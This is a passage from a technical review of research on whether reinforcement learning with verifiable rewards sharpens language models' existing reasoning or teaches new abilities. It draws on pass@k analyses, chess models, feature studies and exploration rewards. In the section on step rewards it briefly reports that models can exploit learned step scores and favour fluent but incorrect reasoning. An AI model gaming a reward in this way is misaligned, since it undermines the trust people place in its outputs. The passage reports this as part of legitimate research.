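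Whether that ability is new depends on how many attempts the model gets. In their illustration, a model that succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time has a 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, chance of completing all five. Raising the success rate of each step to 70% raises that chance to 17%. They treat a 0.24% chance as practically impossible, but with 1,024 attempts, a model with that chance would solve the problem 92% of the time. Some of the problems that seemed impossible may therefore have been solvable with more attempts.

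The evidence about the mechanism is also mixed. Wang and colleagues asked the models to perform each operation separately, supplying the correct earlier results, and multiplied the success rates. This product correlated strongly with success on the whole problem, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96, but for some Llama and Gemma models before training, both values clustered near zero. A high correlation also doesn't show that the product equals the actual success rate, because the two could rise together even if one were always half the other.

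The steps of a real solution are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of a set of twenty-step problems, but misreads the rules in the other half and gets every step wrong. Its average accuracy per step is 50%, and it solves 50% of the problems, whereas multiplying the step accuracies would predict about one in a million. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the product predicts. A model that performs each operation well but doesn't carry the result forward will do worse, as in some of the composition experiments. The test problems here were relatively easy to compose because each one applied the same operation repeatedly.

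Training on single operations also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their earlier skills.

### Predictions at a fixed level and budget

The three explanations make different predictions once researchers fix the number of samples, the sampling settings and the size of a step, such as one algebraic operation. If training sharpens whole traces, the base model should find a sound solution to nearly every problem the trained model solves, within that number of samples. Zhou also predicts that the trained model should do worse mainly on problems where the base model's correct traces were already rare.

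If training sharpens only the individual steps, the model's success rate on whole problems should match the rate calculated from its success rates on the steps, both before and after training, even though the base model may fail every long problem. The step rates must come from the model's own traces, with each step measured given the steps before it, so that the calculation doesn't assume the steps are independent.

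If training improves chaining, a model can solve more problems without performing any individual operation more accurately. Suppose each problem takes five operations, and the model performs each one correctly 90% of the time both before and after training. If errors are independent, it gets all five right in a single attempt 59% of the time. The base model might solve 20% of the problems because it often stops early, while the trained model might solve 80% because it checks its work and tries again. Preventing the trained model from retrying should then remove much of the gain.

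A step counts as discovered only if the base model practically never takes it, even from the right starting point. To test this, researchers could copy a trained model's correct trace up to just before the step and let the base model continue it 8,192 times. If the base model takes the step in one continuation out of fifty, training has only made the step more common. Abdulsalam and colleagues' merged contractions are good candidates because the pretraining data contained none. Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria programs are harder to classify. Their starting model failed 12,800 times to write a whole program, but it might still have written each instruction correctly when given the ones before it.

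## How difficulty, pretraining and training time change the result

A single reinforcement learning run can make a model better at some problems and worse at others. The effect on a problem probably depends on how often the model could solve it before the run, and therefore on pretraining. This dependence is hard to study in public models because outsiders rarely know exactly what data those models were pretrained on. Several groups have therefore pretrained small models on data they control.

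### Chess models with a known history

Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only moves, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and the models learned to predict the next token.

They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles, each a position with a single best line of play. Each fine-tuning trace listed possible continuations, sampled from one of the pretrained models and arranged like a search tree, and ended with the best one. The traces contained no words. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty levels. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

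Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@1 across these runs. In the smallest model, pass@16 also rose, mostly early in training. In the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

### Three kinds of change

To explain the difference, the researchers looked at individual positions. They estimated the probability of every legal move by averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces, then compared a fine-tuned model with 50 million parameters with the same model at later stages of reinforcement learning. They highlight three kinds of change:

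| Change | Definition | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move | The correct move was already among the model's three likeliest and gains probability | Dominates on easy puzzles |
| "Tail discovery" | The correct move had a probability below 5% and enters the top three | More common on harder puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three, while the wrong move that was the model's favourite gains probability | More common on harder puzzles |

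Reinforcement learning both helped more and hurt more on hard puzzles. In one puzzle from the hardest level, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a considerable share.

A mixture of these changes can raise pass@1 and leave pass@16 where it was. Take three puzzles that each need one move:

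| Change | pass@1, before → after | pass@16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move strengthened | 40% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Correct move raised from the tail | 2% → 30% | 28% → 100% |
| Wrong move strengthened | 8% → 0.1% | 74% → 2% |
| Average | 17% → 37% | 67% → 67% |

Pass@16 barely changes on the first puzzle, because 16 attempts nearly always solved it already. The loss on the third puzzle cancels the gain on the second.

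The choice of training puzzles may explain some of the harm. Most were easy, and according to Zhou's account of shrinking coverage, training on easier problems can make a model's rare successes on hard ones even rarer.

"Tail discovery" is also a generous name. A move with a probability just under 5% appears at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time, and almost always in 256, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues' tests this would be sharpening. It looks different when a solution needs several such moves, because three in a row at 5% each would come up about once in 8,000 attempts.

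### One exponent for every position

Power sampling, which raises the probabilities of whole traces to a fixed power, reproduced much of the gain from GRPO in some tests. Shen and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning had done something similar to the chess moves:

probability after reinforcement learning ∝ (probability after fine-tuning)^α

If this held exactly, the two sets of log probabilities, each with its average at that position subtracted, would lie on a straight line with slope α. After 750 steps, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.13 and an R² of 0.56, so one exponent accounted for 56% of the variation. The model had become somewhat sharper on average, but unevenly. When the researchers fitted each position separately, the middle half of the slopes ranged from 0.99, which is no sharpening, to 1.38.

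The exponent that brought the two move distributions closest together was 1.35, but applying it removed only 17% of the difference between them.

A single exponent fits badly partly because it can't change how the moves rank by probability. Suppose five moves have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%, and the last is correct. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them cuts the correct move's probability to 0.4%. No positive exponent can bring that move into the top three, so tail discovery is impossible under this formula.

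The poor fit rules out uniform sharpening that ignores correctness, not sharpening in general. Ideal training uses information about which move is correct, and with β = 0.2 it would raise that same move from 4% to 86%. This is still sharpening in the sense that it only reweights moves the model already makes.

The reasoning traces changed too. The models considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves. But they looked no further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. If this is chaining, it consists of trying more options rather than planning longer sequences.

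### Predicting the gains from pretraining

Pretraining influenced the outcome in two ways. Models that predicted human games better were more accurate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster as reinforcement learning continued. Shen and colleagues combine these in one scaling law:

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the accuracy at a reference compute C₀ of 10²⁰ operations, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

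In the fit for puzzles of intermediate difficulty, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises f from 24% to 30%. With ten times as many pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds nearly two more percentage points. Model size has a smaller effect on g.

The law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't rise forever. Within that range, its predictions were good. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when one run was left out of the fit and predicted from N and T, and about 5 when every run of the largest model was left out.

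The law also suggests how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, about 10 operations per parameter against 6 in pretraining, because the model must generate it, a reference model must score it, and the update must process it. For the best pass@1, reinforcement learning should get about 20% of the compute at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is best. Nearby splits do almost as well. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of the same compute, so the best split depends on whether a developer needs one reliable answer or can check many.

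Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on mathematical text. They pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, then applied fine-tuning and GRPO to 14 checkpoints. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher accuracy after reinforcement learning, and checkpoints trained on more tokens again improved faster. They used one model size and measured only pass@1, so the results don't test the division of compute or show whether the three kinds of change also occur in language.

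### Problems just out of reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled difficulty more directly. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a test solution as correct only if every step was right.

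On problems of the kind covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Training on problems much harder than those in pretraining did not bring this benefit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability at the "edge of competence", on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves.

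The result on familiar problems is weak evidence for or against sharpening, because pass@128 was already close to its maximum there. The gains at 15 to 20 operations are better evidence, since those problems were longer than the ones that worked best for training. But these gains could still come from more reliable single steps, which make a large difference over 20 operations.

A second experiment varied how much the models had seen of a problem's setting during pretraining. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, plus a small share of two-operation problems in another. They then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they learned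 to solve even its 20-operation problems, though 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is still 100 million tokens.

They also divided a fixed budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, here meaning ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length. On longer problems, a larger share for reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@128. In chess, however, extra reinforcement learning barely improved pass@16. This may be because most of the chess training puzzles were easy, while all of the training problems in this experiment were at the edge of what the model could do.

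### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

The chess models had all been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, which may also have affected the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining, with and without fine-tuning first. After only 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning could raise accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at this early stage failed to improve. Direct reinforcement learning also raised pass@32, but when fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the sharpening in other studies comes from fine-tuning.

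But from about 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended at roughly the same pass@32. Fine-tuning had already expanded coverage, so reinforcement learning had less to add. The two runs' results look opposite partly because the runs had different starting points. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because coverage still shrank at large k in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which started from models with only pretraining.

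On competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased its gains much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did. In the chess law, too, the number of pretraining tokens affects the speed of improvement more than model size does.

### Whether coverage shrinks first or grows first

Training time could reconcile the conflicting results if coverage shrinks at one stage and grows at another. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that shrinking comes first. If one measures advantages against the model's current average reward, their formula for the expected push on a possible next token reduces to

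learning rate × probability × advantage

Suppose a model can choose between three tokens. A familiar one leads to a correct answer half the time, a rare one always does, and a bad one never does. Leaving out the learning rate, the pushes are:

| Token | Early probability | Early push | Late probability | Late push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | +0.114 | 98.5% | −0.0025 |
| Rare | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.0050 |
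| Bad | 39% | −0.121 | 0.5% | −0.0025 |

Early in training, each update raises the familiar token's probability about 16 times as much as the rare token's, and the familiar token becomes dominant. Once the bad token's probability is nearly zero, the familiar token is slightly worse than average, so probability begins to shift from it to the rare token. Yao and colleagues found this sequence in a simulation with three possible actions. They call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration.

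The second stage depends on the rare token being better than the familiar one. If both always led to correct answers, the familiar one would never fall below average, and training would not push the model to switch. The model also has to sample the rare token. If that token has a 1% chance of being sampled in each attempt, a group of eight attempts includes it only about 8% of the time.

Their experiments with language models give little support for the order. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems with standard GRPO, the variety of its next-token choices collapsed. Variety recovered after an initial fall only when they used modified algorithms. Their pass@k scores compare trained models with the base model, so they don't show when coverage changed during training.

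*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* used the same model and training problems and found the opposite order. Among problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, the number the trained model could solve peaked early, while the number of previously solvable problems it could no longer solve kept growing. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

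*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such losses. It treats training as moving probability between strategies that a model shares across problems, and proves that once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Suppose one strategy works for algebra, another for geometry and a third for nothing. At first, both useful strategies can take probability from the third. Once the third has none left, the algebra strategy can gain probability only from the geometry strategy, which lowers the success rate on geometry problems.

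Tang and colleagues also say that discovery came before sharpening in their trillion-parameter model, although better formatting may explain part of the early rise. The late jump in Sun and colleagues' robot-programming task looks more like Yao and colleagues' second stage, because it followed hundreds of training steps with almost no success.

The order that appears may depend on the mix of training problems. In the overtraining study, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16% of training at the start and 64% by the end, so late in training the model mostly practised what it could already do. In the robot-programming task, nearly every problem remained unsolved until the jump, so the model had many solutions still to discover and very little coverage to lose.

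## What changes inside the model

The experiments so far mostly judge a model by what it writes. Researchers can also examine its internal computations to see whether training builds something new or makes more use of what was already there. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether the previous step contained a mistake. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the start of a paragraph.

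The three explanations make overlapping predictions about what changes inside the model. Sharpening and chaining both predict that the trained model will reuse the base model's features, because both build on what the base model can already do. Discovery might produce new features, but it might also use the existing ones in a new sequence.

### Formatting changes first

Autoencoders trained separately on two versions of a model produce different dictionaries, so their features can't be matched directly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* instead uses a single autoencoder trained on activations from the starting model and every saved checkpoint together, which let the researchers follow the same 12,288 features through 600 steps of GRPO. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned.

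Only about ten features changed much, and the changes were largest near the end of the network. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem or to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering, and left its weights alone:

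| Share of answers | Starting model | Starting model with steering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| In the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled accuracy under the strict rule used for the reward. Counting correct answers in any format, the gain was 3.3 points, or four problems if the test had 120, as the percentages suggest. Accuracy plateaued early because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model.

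The method may exaggerate the role of formatting. The researchers measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. A change in how answers begin should be easy to see there, and a fixed opening alone can reproduce much of RLVR's gain in some models. But measuring only at that point could miss a change in how the model handles later steps, such as the tenth step of a calculation.

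The study's behavioural results also favour sharpening, at least on easy problems. One base model eventually solved all 29 grade-school problems it had first failed. It got them right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these successes weren't rare. Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. RLVR therefore passes the test that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu proposed, but only narrowly on GSM8K.

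### Arithmetic features that fade in the base model

The same researchers found a small set of features that seem to take part in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Removing the arithmetic features made almost no difference on logic questions, so they aren't a general reasoning mechanism.

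Holding these features at a fixed strength in the base model added about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a trace in the trained model but gradually faded in the base model.

Chaining would produce this pattern, because it keeps an existing operation going for longer. But the pattern could also be a side effect of the base model drifting into repetition or unrelated text, since its arithmetic features will fade when it stops doing arithmetic. Giving both models the same partly finished calculation and comparing their activations at the next step would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers established the effect of removal only at 1.5 billion parameters, and their tests on models with 3 and 7 billion were inconclusive.

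### Features that seem new

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes closest to providing direct internal evidence for discovery. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and tracked 24,576 features across 29 checkpoints. They scored each feature by how much more it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words. Thirteen features scored near zero at first and clearly above zero by the end. One responded to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to "we can write" before a new equation, and a third to the first words of a plan, such as "Identify the condition". The researchers conclude that RLVR seems to construct these behaviours "from scratch".

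A score near zero doesn't show that a feature was missing, though. The score is roughly the feature's share of all activation on reasoning words minus its share on other words. If both shares are 0.10%, the feature is active on both kinds of words but its score is zero. If training then moves the shares to 0.12% and 0.08%, the score becomes positive even though no new feature has appeared. The paper also states that none of the 13 features was appreciably active early on, but the trajectories it presents show the score, not how active each feature was.

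The choice of dictionary adds to the doubt. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so its features best describe the finished model. The earliest checkpoint they followed was from step 2, so they left out the base model. A simple check would be to run the base model on the trained model's traces. If a "new" feature activates there too, the base model already had it but seldom wrote the text that activates it.

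Comparing models trained on problems of different difficulty gives another reason for caution. The researchers sorted the training problems by how many of eight attempts the base model got right, trained a separate model on each group, and counted the features that emerged in that group alone:

| Training problems | Features that emerged only there | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
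| Easy (all eight attempts correct) | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium (some correct) | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard (none correct) | 35 | 31.9% |

The base model scored 30.9%, so the training that produced by far the most new features improved the score least. Some of the 35 features promote words used in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume". The paper calls the uninterpreted ones "most likely statistical artifacts". That is plausible because the selection rule required a feature's gain to be in the top 0.5%. In a dictionary of this size, about 123 features meet that condition however small the gains are.

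Features can also track the wording of reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 setups. Inserting a few words associated with these features into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. The researchers then had another language model look for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. For every one, it found ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't.

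Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread across many features, which their test would miss. But their result offers a simpler explanation for the 13 emerging features. If a model writes "we can write" more often, its feature for that phrase will be more active, whether or not its mathematics has improved. The evidence for the arithmetic features is stronger, because removing them damages the calculations.

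### Recognising mistakes

If RLVR made a model better at recognizing errors internally, a probe might detect them more easily as training went on. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, taken between steps 200 and 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They took grade-school problems the model had solved, planted a mistake in an early step of the solution, such as adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. A probe then read the activations at a later step that depended on the altered one.

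The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen trace with a mistake above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. A second probe, used to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model produces answers and left its reasoning unchanged.

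Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta read the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which fits sharpening. But the rise in coverage points to discovery, which predicts that a model will solve problems it previously failed in 256 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, by contrast, coverage stayed flat or fell.

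These numbers give little support to either reading. The pass@256 test used 128 problems, so coverage rose from 121 solved problems to 124. If three problems changed and each was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Ideal sharpening can also raise coverage, because it makes every correct trace more likely.

The flat probe score is also weak evidence. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps, but in the fixed-feature study most of the internal change happened in the first 50. There may also have been little left to improve, since the same kind of probe scored 0.98 with more data and an earlier layer.

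More importantly, chaining doesn't require a clearer internal signal of error. Before training, a model could detect a mistake but carry on regardless, and training could teach it to stop and correct the mistake. The probe would give the same score before and after. A more direct test would be to plant mistakes and compare how often the model recovers from them at different checkpoints.

### Steering a base model with a trained one

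The best internal evidence that RLVR reuses existing abilities comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a small autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations.

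They then ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the text, and at each token the researchers compared its choice with the reasoning model's. Where the two differed, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the base model got the corresponding push. Three of their comparisons used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with these results on MATH500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
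|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the others, averaged over all sizes and three benchmarks. For the first group, it affected only around 5–12% of tokens. Choosing behaviour categories at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their directions might be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

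The 76% average also overstates recovery for the larger models. On MATH500 and a second set of competition problems, recovery for the 7B and 32B models was between 49% and 60%, so roughly half of their gain remains unexplained.

The steered base model also had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which had been through the training under study and indicated where to intervene and what kind of step to take. The researchers had trained the steering directions to make the base model choose the reasoning model's next token. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when something else directs it. According to the chaining explanation, RLVR teaches the model to direct these steps itself, so this result supports chaining at least as well as sharpening.

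### Few weights appear to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' weights before and after training. Reinforcement learning typically left 70–95% of them effectively unchanged, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. These results suggest, but do not establish, that reinforcement learning only lightly adjusts what is already there.

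But rejection fine-tuning, which is also supervised, left 91% of the weights unchanged in one model. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Even a small share of the weights can be a large number, since 14% of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters is about 94 billion. The changes were spread over nearly all parts of the network and weren't confined to a few directions.

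Rounding hides many of the other changes. These models store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, and most individual updates in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 before the stored value changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that the effect is weak when the weights are stored more precisely. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that matter most to each layer's main structure, and that rounding only makes this pattern more visible. Even if that is right, the number of changed weights doesn't show whether the model learned a new method or began using an existing one more reliably.

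### Looking where the base model fails

Apart from the steering experiments, which used models of up to 32 billion parameters, these activation studies mostly examined models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters working on school mathematics. Sharpening is most likely to dominate in that setting, even if RLVR has other effects elsewhere. At the first checkpoint, Bangera and Gupta's model could already solve all but seven of its 128 problems within 256 attempts, so there was almost nothing left to discover.

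Sun and colleagues' robot-programming task would be a better one to study, because their model almost always failed for hundreds of training steps before its success rate jumped. Tracking a fixed set of features through that run would show whether the ones the model ended up using grew steadily before the jump or appeared with it. Researchers could then remove those features from the trained model to see whether its programs depend on them. They could also have the starting model read a correct program to see whether it already had the features.

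## Training methods designed to go beyond sharpening

Researchers can test why RLVR narrows the set of problems a model can solve by changing the training method. If the algorithm causes the narrowing, a better algorithm should remove it without new information. If the limit lies in the base model, getting past it should require outside help, such as another model's solutions.

A training method can raise pass@256 by keeping the model from losing problems it could already solve, or by enabling it to solve problems the base model couldn't. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the method goes beyond sharpening. Telling the two apart requires counting lost and gained problems separately. If the method uses a teacher, one also needs to know how much the teacher's solutions improve the model without reinforcement learning.

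### Extra reward for rare proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a lucky answer can't pass as a proof. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it to write proofs. Standard GRPO raised the model's success rate when it had up to 16 attempts per theorem but lowered it when it had hundreds.

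To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training and checked which ones GRPO had made more likely. It had often raised the probability of common proofs, but almost never that of the rarest. Rare proofs matter most when the model makes many attempts at each theorem, because theorems with common proofs are then almost certain to be solved anyway.

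Their remedy is to pay less for common proofs. A correct proof earns

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

where G is the number of attempts and rank 1 is the attempt the model considers most likely. With 32 attempts, the most likely one earns about 0.76 if it is correct and the least likely earns 1. Wrong proofs still earn 0. If nearly all attempts succeed, the commonest proofs earn less than the group's average, so GRPO makes them less likely even though they are correct.

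The model trained on each of 9,600 theorems only once, so it attempted each one before learning from it. With 32 attempts per theorem, the untrained model proved 7,707, standard GRPO 7,860, and the best new version 8,065. That version also made two rounds of updates on each batch. The first round raises the probability of common proofs to the clipping limit, so more of the second round's effect goes to rare ones.

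The new version also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, so He and colleagues tested the penalty alone. It prevented the loss at large budgets but brought no substantial gain over the starting model. The further gain must therefore come from the changes that favour rare proofs. In a larger run with all these changes, pass@128 rose from 83.1% to 88.8% on 200 held-out theorems, but only from 49.2% to 50.6% on MiniF2F, a standard benchmark.

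The extra theorems may not count as discovery. An earlier search that used a great deal of compute had already found proofs for nearly all the training theorems, and proof-writing models can keep finding new proofs over hundreds of thousands of attempts. The starting model might therefore have proved many of the extra theorems with more samples.

A simpler change, penalising only failures, may also help. *CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence that this improves pass@k at every budget, while reinforcing only successes reduces variety.

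### Rewards for novelty

A trace can be unlikely only because it words a common solution in an unusual way. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore measured novelty inside the model. They averaged the activations of the last layer over a trace to get one vector, h, and added a bonus to the reward for correctness:

bonus = β × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

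Here β sets the size of the bonus, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight traces have the same vector of length 1, and the eighth has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If λ is tiny and β = 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7, and the eighth gets about 1.

With this bonus, the already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did as well on AIME 2024 with 80 samples as the GRPO version did with 256. On three mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat the starting model at large k, while standard GRPO did worse than the starting model. On these benchmarks, it needed between a quarter and a half as many samples to match the pass@256 of the model trained with the rare-trace reward, although it did slightly worse than that model on AIME with fewer than 64 samples.

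Tuyls and colleagues argue that this goes beyond sharpening, because the new model's responses tended to be less likely under the starting model, while the GRPO-trained model's tended to be more likely. But this comparison included wrong answers, so the less likely responses weren't necessarily useful. A better test would give the starting model thousands of attempts at the problems that only the new model solved. Tuyls and colleagues compared the trained models using at most 256 samples.

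They also used the novelty measure without any further training, sampling a large pool of responses from a model and using the measure to choose the most varied ones to check. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on four of five tasks. The original model had written every response in the pool, so this gain came entirely from choosing better among responses it could already produce. Part of the gain from training may also come from better selection. The weakest models gained nothing from this method or did worse.

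### Rewards for progress within a trace

An older idea is to reward useful steps even in traces that fail. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defined the progress of a step as

chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

They estimated the chances of success before and after a step by having a second model, the prover, finish the solution many times from each point, and then trained a network to predict the result. Suppose the prover succeeds 20% of the time before a step and 50% after it. The step earns +0.3 even if a later mistake makes the trace fail, so a group of failed traces can still produce a training signal.

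The prover has to differ from the model being trained, because that model's own progress scores would give the same updates as outcome rewards. It also can't be too strong, because a prover that succeeds from any starting point gives every step a score near zero. The fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover tested for both the 2B and 9B Gemma models, so the gains didn't depend on a stronger teacher. The extra information came from applying the same answer checker to many partial solutions.

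Progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards and reached a given accuracy about six times as fast. For the 2B model, they also gave higher pass@N at every budget up to 128 samples, whereas outcome rewards gave lower pass@N than the fine-tuned starting model from 64 samples onwards. Setlur and Kumar cite this work as a case where reinforcement learning found solutions that weren't in the base model, because the trained model solved many problems that its starting model had missed in 256 samples.

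However, the trained model used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions at each step. Setlur and colleagues found that this search also improved models without reinforcement learning, so it may explain some of the newly solved problems. Giving the starting model the same search on those problems would separate the effect of search from that of training, but their test on hard problems compared the two trained models instead.

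*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to long reasoning traces. The method stops the model after each segment of its reasoning, makes it answer immediately, and rewards segments that improve its chance of being right. Accuracy rose two to three times as much as with GRPO, and the model needed about a third fewer tokens. These results concern accuracy and efficiency, so they don't show that coverage grew.

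Later work found problems with rewarding steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores can be biased and that models can exploit them. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bonuses for steps in wrong traces can lead training to favour fluent but incorrect reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that a model may write needless steps if every correct step earns a reward. Progress rewards avoid this last problem in principle, since a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns nothing.

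### Flatter optimisation

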